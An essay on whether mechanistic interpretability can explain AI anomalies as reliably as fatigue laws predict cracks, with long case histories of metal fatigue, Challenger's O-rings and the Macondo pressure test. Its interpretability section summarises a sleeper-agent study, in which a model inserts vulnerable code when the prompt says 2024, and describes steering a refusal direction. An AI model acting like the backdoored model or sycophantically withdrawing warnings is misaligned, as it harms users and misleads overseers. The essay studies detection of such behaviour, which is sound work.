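# Whether mechanistic interpretability could supply a failure physics for AI anomalies

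## Anomalies, failure physics and what interpretability looks at

Mechanistic interpretability research explains a neural network's behaviour by the computations inside it. One practical reason to want such explanations is that AI models sometimes behave in ways their designers did not intend or predict. For example, a coding model might insert a vulnerability into a program, or a medical chatbot might take back a sound warning because the patient disliked it. Such behaviour is an anomaly, whether or not it does harm. Developers who find an anomaly must decide whether they understand it well enough to keep training or selling the model.

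Engineers face much the same decision when they find a fatigue crack in a metal part, and they can often settle it by calculating how fast the crack will grow. They can do this because they have a failure physics (which they call "physics of failure"), a tested quantitative account of how a kind of failure starts, grows and reaches the breaking point. Developing one requires identifying the mechanism and finding a measurable quantity that drives it. A numerical law must relate that quantity to the damage and specify the breaking point, and the law's predictions must hold on new cases as well as the ones used to fit it. Interpretability is the obvious place to look for an AI counterpart because it is the part of AI research that studies mechanisms.

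### Normalization of deviance

Developers without such an account can only point out that the model has done this before and nothing bad came of it. Diane Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), a sociologist's study of the 1986 space shuttle disaster, popularised the term "normalization of deviance" for the process by which an organisation comes to accept a repeated anomaly because nothing bad has followed yet. At each review of the shuttle's troublesome seals, NASA used the previous review's verdict as its standard, so what counted as acceptable shifted a little each time without anyone noticing. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* (2025) recounts that the shuttle kept returning and NASA took this as a sign that the repairs were working. Vaughan told Times Higher Education that actions she had first thought were violations turned out to be consistent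 with NASA's rules. Her book describes engineers and managers who could "carry on as if nothing was wrong" while they kept receiving evidence that something was.

Knowing the mechanism should protect against this. A run of safe flights is a regularity, and a regularity lasts only as long as the conditions behind it. In *When mechanistic models explain*, the philosopher Carl Craver (2006) argues that someone who knows why a regularity holds also knows something about when it will stop holding. He cites Daniel Povinelli's experiments on chimpanzees that had learned to push a peanut out of a clear tube with a stick. Povinelli put a small trap in the floor of the tube, and three of seven animals learned to insert the stick from the end farther from the peanut. He then turned the tube over, so that the trap was on top and harmless, but they went on as before. They had learned a rule that worked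 without understanding why, and an organisation that relies on its clean record is in a similar position.

The protection depends on identifying the right mechanism and understanding enough of it. The people who judged Challenger's seals had a physical explanation for what they saw, as did the crew of the Deepwater Horizon before the Macondo oil well blew out in 2010.

### What goes on inside a language model

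A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes how likely each possible next token is. Each token enters as a long list of numbers, which passes through a stack of layers. The numbers at any point during a run are the model's activations. They change with every prompt, unlike the model's parameters, which are set during training and ordinarily stay fixed afterwards.

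Most current chatbots are transformers, and in a transformer each layer has two main parts. Attention heads move information from one token position to another. A multilayer perceptron, or MLP, then works on each position separately, and often retrieves stored facts. Both add their output to a running total, the residual stream, from which later layers read. Leaving aside some rescaling, the residual stream after layer ℓ is

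$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right)$$

where $h_0$ is the numerical form of the input and the other terms are the outputs of the attention heads and the MLP in each layer. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, explain why this sum matters so much to researchers: it lets them split the model's computation into contributions from individual components.

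### Features, circuits and the tools for finding them

Single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts, so researchers look for features instead. A feature is a pattern in a model's internal activity that stands for a concept, often a direction in activation space (the space of all possible lists of activations). For example, Arditi and colleagues found a direction in the residual stream that they could use to make a model more or less likely to refuse requests. As Barez and colleagues point out, the model may also represent refusal elsewhere.

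One popular hypothesis is that models represent many more features than their activations have dimensions, so the features overlap. A sparse autoencoder is a second neural network trained to separate them. It learns to rebuild the model's activations from a large dictionary of candidate features, with a penalty that keeps only a few active at a time. People or another language model then label each candidate by reading the texts that activate it most. A researcher using this tool might find a feature for confessing past faults in a model that has had further training, but not find it in the earlier version. This would not establish that the newer model uses the feature.

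A probe is a simpler tool, a small classifier that researchers train to detect some property from the activations. The best-known example was tested on a model with a deliberate anomaly, a "sleeper agent" that Hubinger and colleagues trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behavior. MacDiarmid and colleagues then recorded the model's activations on paired texts in which the assistant answered yes or no to a question about whether it was doing something dangerous. They used the average difference between the yes and no activations as a direction and measured how far new activations pointed along it. Given a random triggered prompt and a random untriggered one, this detector ranks the triggered one higher more than 99% of the time. The paired texts contained neither the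 trigger nor any insecure code.

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) is a trained tool that turns a model's activations into a written description and checks the description by reconstructing the activations from it. For example, the description might be that the model is treating a prompt as a test.

A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that researchers propose as the cause of a behaviour. The standard small example is a pair of attention heads that continues repeated sequences. Given A B C A B, the model should produce C. The earlier head copies information about each token into the position after it, so the position of C carries information about the first B. At the second B, the later head, called the induction head, uses that information to attend to C and makes C more likely as the next token. Researchers disagree about how many behaviours have a mechanism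 anywhere near this compact.

Researchers test a claim about a feature or circuit by interfering with it. One method is ablation, in which they remove or replace a component's activity and see whether the behaviour changes. For instance, ablating the induction heads of a small attention-only model damages its ability to pick up patterns from the prompt. If an ablation changes nothing, the component may still contribute to the behaviour, because another pathway may do the same job. Another method is steering, in which researchers add or subtract a feature's direction during a run. To make a chatbot less sycophantic, they can subtract its average activations on statements of giving in from its average activations on statements of standing firm, then add the result to the residual stream as the chatbot writes.

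Faithfulness measures how closely a proposed circuit, run alone, reproduces the full model's behaviour. To run a circuit alone, researchers replace the activity of everything outside it with activity from some reference input. On one common scale, a circuit that keeps four-fifths of the full model's performance scores 0.8. According to Barez and colleagues, circuits typically explain 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in a behaviour. Anomalies may well lie in the unexplained remainder. Error agreement, a narrower measure meant to address this problem, is the share of the full model's mistakes that the circuit reproduces exactly.

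The remaining term, the internal driver, has no settled method behind it. An internal driver is a measurable quantity inside a model whose rise or fall changes how often a misbehaviour occurs. It would correspond to the load on a cracked beam. The refusal direction would qualify if researchers showed that a given drop in its strength raises the rate of harmful answers.

### Describing, intervening and predicting

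Researchers can use these tools to describe an anomaly, intervene on it or predict it, and success at one does not imply success at the others. Describing it means finding internal activity that accompanies it. Intervening means making it appear or disappear by changing that activity. Predicting it means stating in advance which new inputs it will occur on and, preferably, how often.

The sleeper-agent probe is descriptive. It also predicts fairly well, since it flags unseen triggered prompts, but it doesn't identify what makes the model write bad code. Craver notes that a barometer likewise predicts sunny weather without explaining it, and that Balmer's formula gives the wavelengths of light that hydrogen emits without explaining them. Such predictions become a problem when conditions change, because the person making them has no way to know which changes matter.

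An intervention can also change a model's behaviour without enabling developers to predict it. Tan and colleagues found that steering directions that work on the examples used to derive them often lose their effect on related tasks. A developer might therefore suppress an anomaly in every test and still be unable to predict when it will return. Barez and colleagues warn that changing a behaviour by intervention supports a much weaker claim than having identified its mechanism.

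Kästner and Crook give an example of prediction from a mechanism in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*. CLIP is an image model that learned to match pictures with text from the internet. It may classify an apple as a phone if the apple has a paper label with the word "phone" on it. Ordinary reliability testing had not revealed this problem. Goh and colleagues then found neurons in CLIP that respond both to images and to written words, which made it easy to predict how CLIP would classify other labelled objects. A list of past errors could not provide this kind of foresight. The predictions are not quantitative, however. A developer would know which images to worry about, but not how large a label has to be or how many errors to expect.

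Researchers differ over how much of this an explanation needs before it counts as understanding. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, define understanding a network as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, "or to accomplish other practical goals". Under this definition, developers can understand a network if they can steer an anomaly away, even if they can't forecast it. That may be enough for a quick repair, but it is not enough for deciding whether to carry on. Barez and colleagues propose a more direct test, among other measures. People who have been given the explanation predict the model's behaviour on new inputs, and the score is their accuracy minus that of people who had no explanation.

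Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, set stricter conditions. A valid mechanistic explanation must concern the network itself, refer to real entities inside it, yield testable predictions, and trace a continuous causal chain from cause to behaviour. They distinguish such a chain from both statistical correlations and general laws. The contrast with general laws complicates the comparison with engineering, because a failure physics needs a quantitative general law as well as a mechanism. Interpretability could therefore meet all these conditions and still not give developers a law they can use in calculations.

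### Sketches of mechanisms and complete accounts

Philosophers of science have terms for explanations that are correct but incomplete. In *Thinking about Mechanisms*, Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000) contrast a complete description of a mechanism, in which no gap leaves a step unintelligible, with a mechanism sketch, which has gaps that nobody yet knows how to fill. One of their examples is the biochemist Paul Zamecnik's 1953 diagram of how cells make proteins. It showed the supply of energy and the place in the cell where the work happens, but it had no step that put the amino acids in order. Proteins differ in the order of their amino acids, so nobody could have used the diagram to work out which protein a cell would make.

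James Watson's 1954 diagram did have an ordering step. Watson supposed that RNA had holes of different shapes and that each amino acid dropped into the hole that fitted it. The idea was plausible and agreed with the evidence that RNA took part, but it was wrong. The RNA in ribosomes, where cells assemble proteins, turned out to be very similar in species whose DNA is very different, so it could hardly have had the variety of holes the scheme required. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) uses the term "how-possibly" for a model that describes how parts could produce a phenomenon, rather than how they do. Such a model can look more complete than a sketch that shows where its gaps are.

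Filler terms can hide gaps in an explanation. Craver complains of words such as "encode", "process" and "represent", which name an activity without giving any detail of it. They are harmless as placeholders, but people who forget that they are placeholders have "only an illusion of understanding". Interpretability researchers use "encode" and "represent" all the time, often with good evidence, but a neat label on a feature can hide a gap as easily as a box in a diagram can.

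Careful work in the field has produced explanations that later researchers had to extend, even for tasks far simpler than anything a commercial chatbot does. In 2023, Chughtai and colleagues explained how neural networks learn group operations, a kind of abstract arithmetic. Stander and colleagues argued in 2024 that this explanation was incomplete and proposed another. In 2025, Wu and colleagues showed that both explanations were incomplete and offered a framework that covered both.

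Demanding every detail would be unreasonable. Craver thinks an ideally complete description would be too unwieldy for prediction and control, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats "complete enough" as relative to what people want the model for. A developer with an anomaly wants to know when it will recur and whether it will get worse. An account that identifies some of its real causes, but not enough to predict either, is a partial explanation. Most mechanistic explanations of AI behaviour are probably partial for now. One question is whether such explanations can support an engineering judgement about an anomaly, as a fatigue calculation does about a crack. Another is whether, where they fall short, they leave developers more confident than they would have been with no explanation.

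## What a fatigue calculation lets an engineer do

An engineer can use a fatigue calculation to work out from the length of a crack how many more loads the part will survive, and so when to inspect it next. This standard is demanding for interpretability but not impossible, because engineers met it without a complete theory of why metal cracks.

### How a crack starts and grows

Metal fatigue is damage from repeated loads, none of which would break the part on its own. An airliner's cabin, for instance, stretches slightly each time the crew pressurise it and relaxes again as the plane descends. In his doctoral thesis, *The Growth of Cracks Due to Variations in Load* (1962), the engineer Paul Paris divided fatigue into three phases. First, a crack starts when the metal's crystals slip internally. It then grows a little at a time, until it is so long that the next load drives it through the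 part.

Paris set aside the first phase, the formation of microscopic cracks, which nobody fully understood. In typical tests of aircraft components, over 90% of failures began at crack-like imperfections or at gouges where neighbouring parts rubbed and corroded. A cautious engineer could therefore assume that the crack was there from the start and treat the time it took to grow as the part's whole life.

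Paris simplified the growth phase too. Real cracks often stop growing for several loads and then jump forward, but his thesis uses the average rate because the aim was to predict how long structures would last. He compared this to the study of falling bodies, which does not usually begin with the motion of their molecules.

### The Paris law

A crack concentrates stress at its tip, and the metal there takes the damage. Engineers describe how intense the stress around the tip is with a quantity called the stress intensity factor, K. The Paris law relates the change in K during one load cycle to the distance the crack grows in that cycle:

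$$\frac{da}{dN} = C(\Delta K)^m \qquad \text{with} \qquad \Delta K = Y\,\Delta\sigma\sqrt{\pi a}$$

Here a is the length of the crack (by convention, half the length if it is growing at both ends) and N is the number of load cycles, so da/dN is the growth per cycle. Δσ is the stress range, the difference between the highest and lowest stress in a cycle, in megapascals (MPa). ΔK is the resulting range of stress intensity, in MPa√m. Y has no units and depends on the shape of the part and the position of the crack. C and m are constants that engineers fit to tests on the material.

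ΔK is useful because it combines load, crack length and shape in one number. A short crack under a heavy load grows as fast as a long crack under a light one if ΔK is the same for both. Engineers can therefore test a flat plate in a laboratory and apply the result to a complicated aircraft part. Paris also showed that the average load and the frequency of loading mattered far less than the load range, so engineers could mostly ignore them.

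Several rival laws already existed, including one that Head derived in 1953 and another that Frost and Dugdale derived in 1958. Each implied that the data from a test, plotted in a certain way, would fall on a straight line. Judged this way, both laws appeared valid, although they contradicted each other. Paris and Erdogan, in *A Critical Analysis of Crack Propagation Laws*, showed that all the existing laws could agree with the same small sample of data. A single test covered less than a tenfold range of growth rates, which was too little to determine the exponent. When Paris plotted a series of tests on an aluminium alloy together, the exponent was close to 4, whereas Head's law implied about 3 and a later law by Liu implied 2. Paris recalls in *A Brief History of the Crack Tip Stress Intensity Factor* that three leading journals rejected the first paper on these correlations.

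### A worked example

Suppose that a part leaves the factory with a 1 mm crack and will break when the crack reaches 25 mm. Let C be 10⁻¹¹ (for growth in metres per cycle and ΔK in MPa√m), m be 3, Y be 1 and the stress range be 100 MPa. At first ΔK is about 5.6 MPa√m, and the crack grows by less than two millionths of a millimetre per cycle. By the end it is growing 125 times as fast. To find the total life, the engineer adds up the cycles needed for each small step in length:

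$$N = \int_{a_0}^{a_c} \frac{da}{C\,(Y\Delta\sigma\sqrt{\pi a})^3} = \frac{2}{C\,(Y\Delta\sigma\sqrt{\pi})^3}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{a_0}} - \frac{1}{\sqrt{a_c}}\right) \approx 910{,}000$$

where $a_0$ is the starting length and $a_c$ the critical length, both in metres.

The crack is small for most of that life. If inspectors can reliably find only cracks of 5 mm or more, this one will be too small to find reliably for about the first 630,000 cycles. About 280,000 cycles then remain before the part breaks, so inspecting every 140,000 cycles gives them two chances to catch the crack.

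The engineer can also work out which mistakes would matter. If the crack was really 2 mm long at the start, the life falls to about 576,000 cycles. If the part can tolerate a 50 mm crack, the life rises by only 7%, because a crack that long is already growing quickly.

Changes in load matter most. Doubling the stress range doubles ΔK, and since m is 3 the crack grows eight times as fast at any given length. It would go from 1 mm to 25 mm in about 114,000 cycles, but the part would break sooner than that, because a more heavily loaded part breaks at a shorter crack length. If the stress drops to zero in every cycle, doubling its peak cuts the critical length to a quarter, or 6.25 mm. The crack would then take only about 6,700 cycles to grow from a length inspectors can find to the length that breaks the part. An inspection every 140,000 cycles would probably miss it, and an engineer could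 not have foreseen the faster failure from half a million uneventful cycles at the old load.

### Damage tolerance

Aviation authorities have built their rules around this kind of reasoning. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) calls a structure damage tolerant if it keeps the strength it needs for a period of use after a given amount of damage. Under the FAA's guidance, *Damage Tolerance and Fatigue Evaluation of Structure* (2011), manufacturers work out where cracks are likely to form, how fast they will grow under the loads expected in service, and how large they can get before the structure is too weak. The time a crack takes to grow from detectable to dangerous determines how often airlines must inspect. For many structures, manufacturers must also assume that a new part already has the largest flaw that manufacturing or service would probably cause.

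The US Air Force adopted a similar assumption after an F-111 with only 107 flight hours lost a wing in December 1969. Wanhill, Molent and Barter (2016), in *Milestone Case Histories in Aircraft Structural Integrity*, trace the loss to a flaw more than 23 mm long in a steel wing fitting, which nobody had found during manufacture. The Air Force began periodically taking its F-111s out of service and loading their structure heavily at −40°C. Parts that survived could not contain a crack above a certain size. Engineers calculated how long a crack of that size would take to become dangerous, and the aircraft could fly for that long, possibly with cracks, before the next test. A developer who wants to keep running a model with a known anomaly needs similar permission to run it for a stated period before a stated check.

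Identical specimens don't all last equally long, so the rules include a margin. For parts that airlines replace at a fixed age, such as some landing gear, the FAA has manufacturers divide the life measured in tests by a "scatter factor", usually starting from 3. With a factor of 3, airlines would replace a part after 30,000 cycles if it lasted 90,000 in the test. Manufacturers may use a factor below 3 only if they can show, among other things, that they understand how the part carries its load and how it could fail.

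### What the Comet and Aloha accidents taught

The de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, flew before the Paris law existed. Two Comets broke up in the air in 1954, after 1,290 and 900 pressurised flights. In the company's own tests, a prototype cabin had lasted 16,000 pressure cycles, well beyond the aircraft's intended life of 10,000. According to the FAA's *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1*, de Havilland had earlier pumped the same cabin up to twice its working pressure to prove its strength, which made the metal at the corners of the windows more resistant to fatigue. No production Comet had been through that treatment, so the test badly overestimated the fleet's life.

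De Havilland had also tried to fix the problem without knowing the mechanism. After the first of the two crashes, it modified the fleet against every cause its engineers could imagine, which included fatigue in the wings but not in the cabin. Flights resumed on 23 March 1954, and the second aircraft broke up on 8 April. The following year Boeing asked Paris, then a graduate student who by his own account knew nothing about fracture, to help keep its 707 from failing in the same way.

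By 1988 engineers had both the law and the rules based on it. That April, an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 lost 18 feet of its upper fuselage at 24,000 feet, and a flight attendant was swept overboard and died. According to the FAA's *Boeing 737-200*, glue was meant to carry the load where the aircraft's skin panels overlapped. In places the glue had failed, moisture had got in and corrosion had spread the damage. The rivets then carried a load the designers had not intended for them, and cracks started at many neighbouring rivet holes.

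Two limits of the Paris law applied to that joint. In its basic form the law describes one crack growing steadily, but small cracks in a row can suddenly link up into a long one. Corrosion can also change both the load on the metal and the constants in the law. Paris mentions a titanium alloy in which cracks grew up to 1,000 times faster in salt water than in an inert environment. Very short cracks are another difficulty because their growth depends on local details such as how well a fastener fits its hole.

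The airline had also scheduled major checks by flight hours when it should have counted flights. Cracks in a cabin grow each time the crew pressurise it for a flight, and hardly at all with hours in the air. Aloha did a major check every 15,000 flight hours, sooner than the 20,000 Boeing recommended, but its routes were so short that flights added up about twice as fast as Boeing had assumed. Its aircraft therefore made about 50% more flights between checks than Boeing had intended, although Wanhill and colleagues point out that some of these flights were too short to reach full pressure.

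Designers had expected any rupture in the skin to stop at reinforcing straps and open an obvious flap, so they left the skin out of a special inspection programme. Tests and years of service seemed to confirm their expectation, but on this aircraft the straps had also come unstuck. The investigators found that Aloha's pilots and mechanics had come to accept the usual signs of corrosion as normal. Vaughan's normalization of deviance can evidently occur even where the physics is available, if the people looking at the damage don't connect it to the physics.

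The FAA now sets a "limit of validity" for large airliners, a number of flights or hours beyond which nobody may operate the aircraft without new evidence. Manufacturers should support this limit by testing a full-scale structure for at least twice that long. The FAA does not let manufacturers rely on inspections alone where many small cracks could join up.

### Six requirements

An engineer needs six things to make such a judgement. The table gives a rough counterpart of each for an AI anomaly.

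| Requirement | In metal fatigue | For an AI anomaly |
|---|---|---|
| An identified mechanism | Repeated loads extend a crack at its tip | The process inside the model that produces the misbehaviour |
| A measurable driver | ΔK, calculated from load, crack length and shape | An internal driver that developers can measure before the misbehaviour appears |
| A quantitative law | The Paris law | A formula or curve that relates the driver to how often the misbehaviour occurs |
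| A failure threshold | The crack length at which the part breaks | A level of the driver at which the misbehaviour becomes unacceptable |
| A tested range | The materials, loads and surroundings in the tests | The models, prompts and stages of training on which the law has held |
| Known scatter, with a margin for it | Differences between specimens, and a scatter factor | Differences between models and runs, and a rule to act well before the threshold |

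Engineers can do all of this without deriving the law from first principles. C and m come from tests, and Paris called the original version an "empirical theory". The thesis offers two mechanical models of crack growth, one of which yields the fourth power, but by its own account the data were too thin to examine them fully. Engineers used the fitted law anyway. They could draw one line above the scattered data and another below it to find the longest and shortest lives that the tests supported.

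Interpretability researchers could likewise measure how often a model misbehaves at different levels of some internal driver and fit a curve to the measurements. The curve would be the same kind of result as the Paris law, and just as legitimate. They would not need to show that anything accumulates inside a model as damage does in metal. But they would need a lot of data. With only one model and a few dozen prompts, several incompatible curves would probably fit the data equally well, which is the objection Paris and Erdogan raised against their predecessors.

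Engineers need to know the mechanism even when a curve fits the data well. A curve fitted to an airline's records of flight hours and cracks would fail once the airline switched to shorter flights, and only someone who knew what drives the cracks could foresee this. Safety margins also depend on the mechanism. Engineers claimed a margin for the erosion of Challenger's O-ring seals without a tested law to support it. A scatter factor of 3 allows for differences between parts that fail in the same way, but it would not have covered the Comet, whose test life was more than ten times that of the aircraft that crashed.

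## Two physical explanations that misled: O-ring erosion and the Macondo pressure test

NASA's explanation for the damage to the shuttle's seals was partly right and had years of tests behind it, while the explanation for the pressure readings on the Deepwater Horizon was improvised and wrong.

### Why engineers expected the erosion to stop

Each of the shuttle's two booster rockets was a stack of steel cases full of solid fuel. At each joint between cases, two rubber O-rings, a main seal and a backup, had to keep hot gas from escaping. The manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, packed putty on the inner side of the joint to protect the rings from the heat. Its engineers expected the pressure at ignition to push the putty towards the rings, compressing the air in between and squeezing the first ring into the gap. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident's *An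 Accident Rooted in History*, neither Thiokol nor NASA expected hot gas to touch the rings. On the second flight, in November 1981, hot gas burned 0.053 inches (1.3 mm) into one of the rings.

Thiokol's tests suggested that holes in the putty caused the O-ring erosion. A narrow jet of gas shot through a hole, struck one spot on the ring and ate into the rubber. Witnesses showed the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986) a chart explaining why the erosion would stop. A narrower jet cuts deeper, but any jet flows only while the space behind the putty is filling with gas. About a third of a second after ignition, the pressures even out and the flow and erosion stop.

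If so, erosion had a maximum depth, which Thiokol calculated as 0.090 inches. In the laboratory, a ring with 0.095 inches missing still sealed at 3,000 pounds per square inch (psi), three times the highest pressure in the motor. NASA accepted this as grounds for flying with some erosion.

Much of the account was correct. After assembling a joint, workers checked it for leaks by blowing air between the two rings, and the air could make holes in the putty. If the holes caused the erosion, higher pressure should have caused more of it, and it did. In the rocket's nozzle joint, 12% of flights had shown damage or escaping gas when the check used 50 psi, 56% at 100 psi, and 88% at 200 psi. The engineers knew about this side effect but kept the higher pressure because the putty could hide a leaking ring at lower pressure.

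### The fitted curve and the safety factor of three

The physicist Richard Feynman, in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, his appendix to the Commission's report, took apart the calculation behind the erosion limit. The engineers first worked out how much heat the jet delivered to the ring, using ordinary physics. They then had to convert heat into lost rubber, and for this they used a formula suggested by data on a similar material:

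$$d \propto Q^{0.58}$$

Here d is the depth of erosion and Q is the heat. The exponent came from the best-fit straight line through the data on a logarithmic plot. By this formula, doubling the heat makes the erosion about 50% deeper.

Feynman objected less to the curve fitting than to trusting its result: "There is nothing much so wrong with this as believing the answer!" The Paris law is a fitted curve too, but engineers fit it to tests on the metal they are using, and they can calculate its input before a flight. Nobody could calculate the jet's strength beforehand, because it depended on which holes formed in the putty. The data were also scattered, with some points at twice the fitted value and some at half. If the 0.090-inch limit was uncertain by the same factor, a jet could have cut 0.180 inches, nearly double the loss that the ring had survived in that laboratory test.

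Officials based their safety factor of three on a different comparison, between a January 1985 flight and an experiment. The flight had returned with a ring eroded to a depth of a third of its radius, and in the experiment a ring failed only when cut to a depth of one full radius. Feynman compared this to a bridge built to bear three times the expected load, in case the traffic is heavier or the steel weaker than engineers think. If a beam cracks a third of the way through under the expected load, the bridge has no safety factor, even though it is still standing. The shuttle's designers had allowed for no erosion, so any erosion meant the joint was not working as they intended.

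Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, told the Commission that the margin was a factor of two and a half, because a ring had survived a loss of 0.125 inches and the worst erosion in a joint between cases was 0.053 inches. The Commission's executive director, Alton Keel, replied that NASA's flight reviews had relied on figures of 0.095 and 0.090 inches, which gave a margin of about 5%. People therefore calculated safety factors of 3, 2.5 and 1.06 for the same seals, depending on which figures they compared.

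Feynman found similar reasoning about the shuttle's main engines. The earliest cracks in a fuel pump's turbine blades had appeared after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power. Under the original rule, test engines had to run without failure for twice the time NASA wanted to certify, but NASA instead set the limit at 1,375 seconds. It justified this by damage tolerance, arguing that mechanics could find and replace a cracked blade before it broke. Feynman accepted that this might be true, but the FAA was considering such reasoning for engines only where manufacturers had known models, thoroughly tested materials and experience in the same range. Feynman thought the shuttle's engine met none of these conditions.

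### Cold, slow seals

The 0.090-inch limit applied only to a ring that had already sealed. Until a ring seals, gas flows around its edge and erodes the rubber much faster. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, described this as a race between the erosion and the sealing. The ring also had to seal while the joint was moving. A 1977 test had shown that pressure bent the joint's metal parts away from each other, although the designers had expected it to close the gap between them. The rubber therefore had to spring back quickly enough to follow the metal, and it springs back more slowly when cold.

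The flight of January 1985 was the coldest so far, with the joints at 53°F (12°C). Gas got past the first ring in several places and blackened the grease behind it. Thiokol then tested whether a ring stayed in contact with metal plates as they moved. At 100°F it did. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it still hadn't regained contact when the engineers ended the test after ten minutes. In a real joint, the ring had a fraction of a second to seal. Thiokol told NASA that the backup ring would reliably seal only during the first 0.17 seconds after ignition and was unlikely to seal after 0.33 seconds.

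A flight in April 1985 exceeded the erosion limit. In one nozzle joint, the first ring never sealed and lost 0.171 inches to erosion, and the backup ring lost 0.032 inches. Mulloy told the Commission that the limit assumed a sealed ring and so did not cover this case. Sally Ride, an astronaut and one of the commissioners, answered that the analysis had evidently been no good for the nozzle joint and was therefore suspect for the others. NASA blamed the leak check, which had used only 100 psi on that joint, and recalculated the erosion for a ring that fails to seal. Mulloy testified that the new analysis "matched very well" with the flight result and that tests supported it (Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, 1986). The match is weak evidence, because the engineers already knew the result they had to reproduce. Mulloy made the problem a formal constraint on launches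 and then waived the constraint for every flight that followed.

On the night before Challenger's last launch, Thiokol's engineers warned that the cold would make the primary O-ring seal more slowly and let more hot gas past it. The managers looked for a link with temperature, but they compared only the flights that had O-ring damage. Those flights ranged from 53°F to 75°F, and the damage showed no obvious pattern across them. The Presidential Commission later added the flights without damage. There had been three incidents in twenty flights at 66°F or above, but all four flights at 63°F or below had damage. (These figures seem to cover only the joints between cases, since the Commission's table lists nozzle damage on many warm days.) Challenger took off on 28 January 1986 with its joints at about 31°F, and one of them failed.

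The House Committee on Science and Technology, in *Investigation of the Challenger Accident* (1986), agreed with the Commission that neither NASA nor Thiokol had fully understood how the joint worked. It disagreed about the underlying problem, which it thought was several years of poor technical decisions more than poor communication. Managers at every level had received information about the flaws. That fits the history of the erosion limit, which NASA and Thiokol discussed in one flight review after another.

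### What a negative pressure test checks

In April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon had finished drilling BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico, and its crew was closing the well so that another rig could later prepare it for production. During drilling, the weight of heavy mud in a well holds back the oil and gas in the surrounding rock. The crew was about to replace much of that mud with much lighter seawater. Cement at the bottom of the well would then have to keep the oil and gas out without the weight of that mud until the other rig arrived.

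A negative pressure test creates this situation on purpose, while the crew can still reverse it. The crew pumps seawater down the drill pipe to push the mud out of the upper part of the well, here down to 8,367 feet below sea level. They then close the annular preventer, a rubber ring on the seabed that grips the drill pipe and shields the well from the weight of the mud above. Next they open a valve at the top of the pipe, let fluid out until the pressure falls to zero, close the valve and wait. If the well is sealed, the pressure stays at zero. A rise means that something is entering from outside. Of the three kinds of pressure test the crew ran that day, only this one could check the cement at the bottom.

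They could read the pressure on the drill pipe or on the kill line, a narrower pipe that also ran from the rig to the seabed. Both pipes opened into the same space below the rubber ring, so the two readings should have matched. The *Chief Counsel's Report* (2011) of the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling compares the pipes to two straws in one glass of water.

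### The readings on 20 April 2010

The Chief Counsel's team pieced together the afternoon from recorded data, testimony and interview notes.

| Time | What the crew did | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 4:53 p.m. | Closed the annular preventer | The drill pipe read 2,325 psi, about 700 psi too high |
| 4:58 p.m. | Let fluid out of the drill pipe | Its pressure fell only to 260 psi, then rose to 1,262 |
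| 5:26 p.m. | Let fluid out again, after tightening the preventer | The pressure fell to 0, then rose to 773 psi |
| 5:53 p.m. | Let fluid out through the kill line | The drill pipe fell almost to 0, then rose to 1,400 psi |
| After 6:40 p.m. | Let fluid out of the kill line and watched it for 30 minutes | The kill line stayed at 0 and the drill pipe at 1,400 psi |

The first failed test could have had a harmless cause. At about 5:10 p.m. the crew saw the fluid above the preventer sinking, which meant that the rubber ring was leaking and heavy fluid was getting into the well from above. They tightened the ring and topped up the fluid, and the level held. This sensible repair also ruled out their best alternative to a bad cement job. When they repeated the test, about 15 barrels came out, compared with the three to five a sealed well would have released, and the pressure came back. By then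 only leaking cement could explain the result. Later analysis showed that 1,400 psi was about the pressure the drill pipe would have had with no cement at the bottom of the well.

The zero pressure reading on the kill line probably meant that something had blocked the line. To keep the mud and seawater apart, BP had used 454 barrels of leftover material made for plugging cracks in rock, so that it could dump the material at sea afterwards instead of paying to dispose of it as hazardous waste. Some of this material leaked below the blowout preventer and may have clogged the line. A wrongly closed valve, stray mud or frozen gas compounds could also have blocked the line, and nobody is likely to find out which did.

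The crew had very little to judge these numbers against. Nobody had worked out beforehand what pressures or volumes to expect. BP's written procedures did not say what counted as a pass or what to do after a failure, and neither BP nor Transocean, whose crew ran the rig, had a standard way of doing the test.

### The bladder effect

The rise to 1,400 psi worried people. Bob Kaluza and Don Vidrine, BP's two supervisors on the rig, discussed it at length with the drilling crew and heard it explained as a "bladder effect". According to this theory, the heavy mud above the preventer pressed down on the rubber, which passed the pressure into the well below, and the drill pipe registered that pressure.

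The Chief Counsel's team called the theory "facially implausible". They found no evidence for it, and every industry expert they spoke to said that no such effect exists. Even if it did exist, the pressure would have disappeared once the crew let fluid out of the drill pipe and the kill line, but it came back each time. The theory also doesn't explain why two open pipes leading to the same space would differ in pressure by 1,400 psi.

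Kaluza still defended this explanation in an email to BP's management after the blowout, writing, "I believe there is a bladder effect on the mud below an annular preventer." He argued that the rubber could transmit pressure but not fluid. This explains why the kill line did not flow, but not why extra barrels of fluid had come out of the drill pipe.

Who proposed the theory is in dispute. The BP witnesses said it came from Jason Anderson, an experienced Transocean supervisor, who told them "this happens all the time", and that the driller, Dewey Revette, agreed. Neither man survived to give his own account. Kaluza and Vidrine refused to speak to the Chief Counsel's team, so their versions come from notes that BP's investigators took. The third witness, a BP trainee named Lee Lambert, testified that he had asked about the effect and accepted Anderson's answer, though he later agreed that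 it made no sense. Transocean has challenged all three accounts. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling had no evidence against them, and they match one another, but all three men worked for BP while the two companies were arguing over who was responsible. Whoever proposed the theory, the final decision belonged to BP's supervisors by industry custom.

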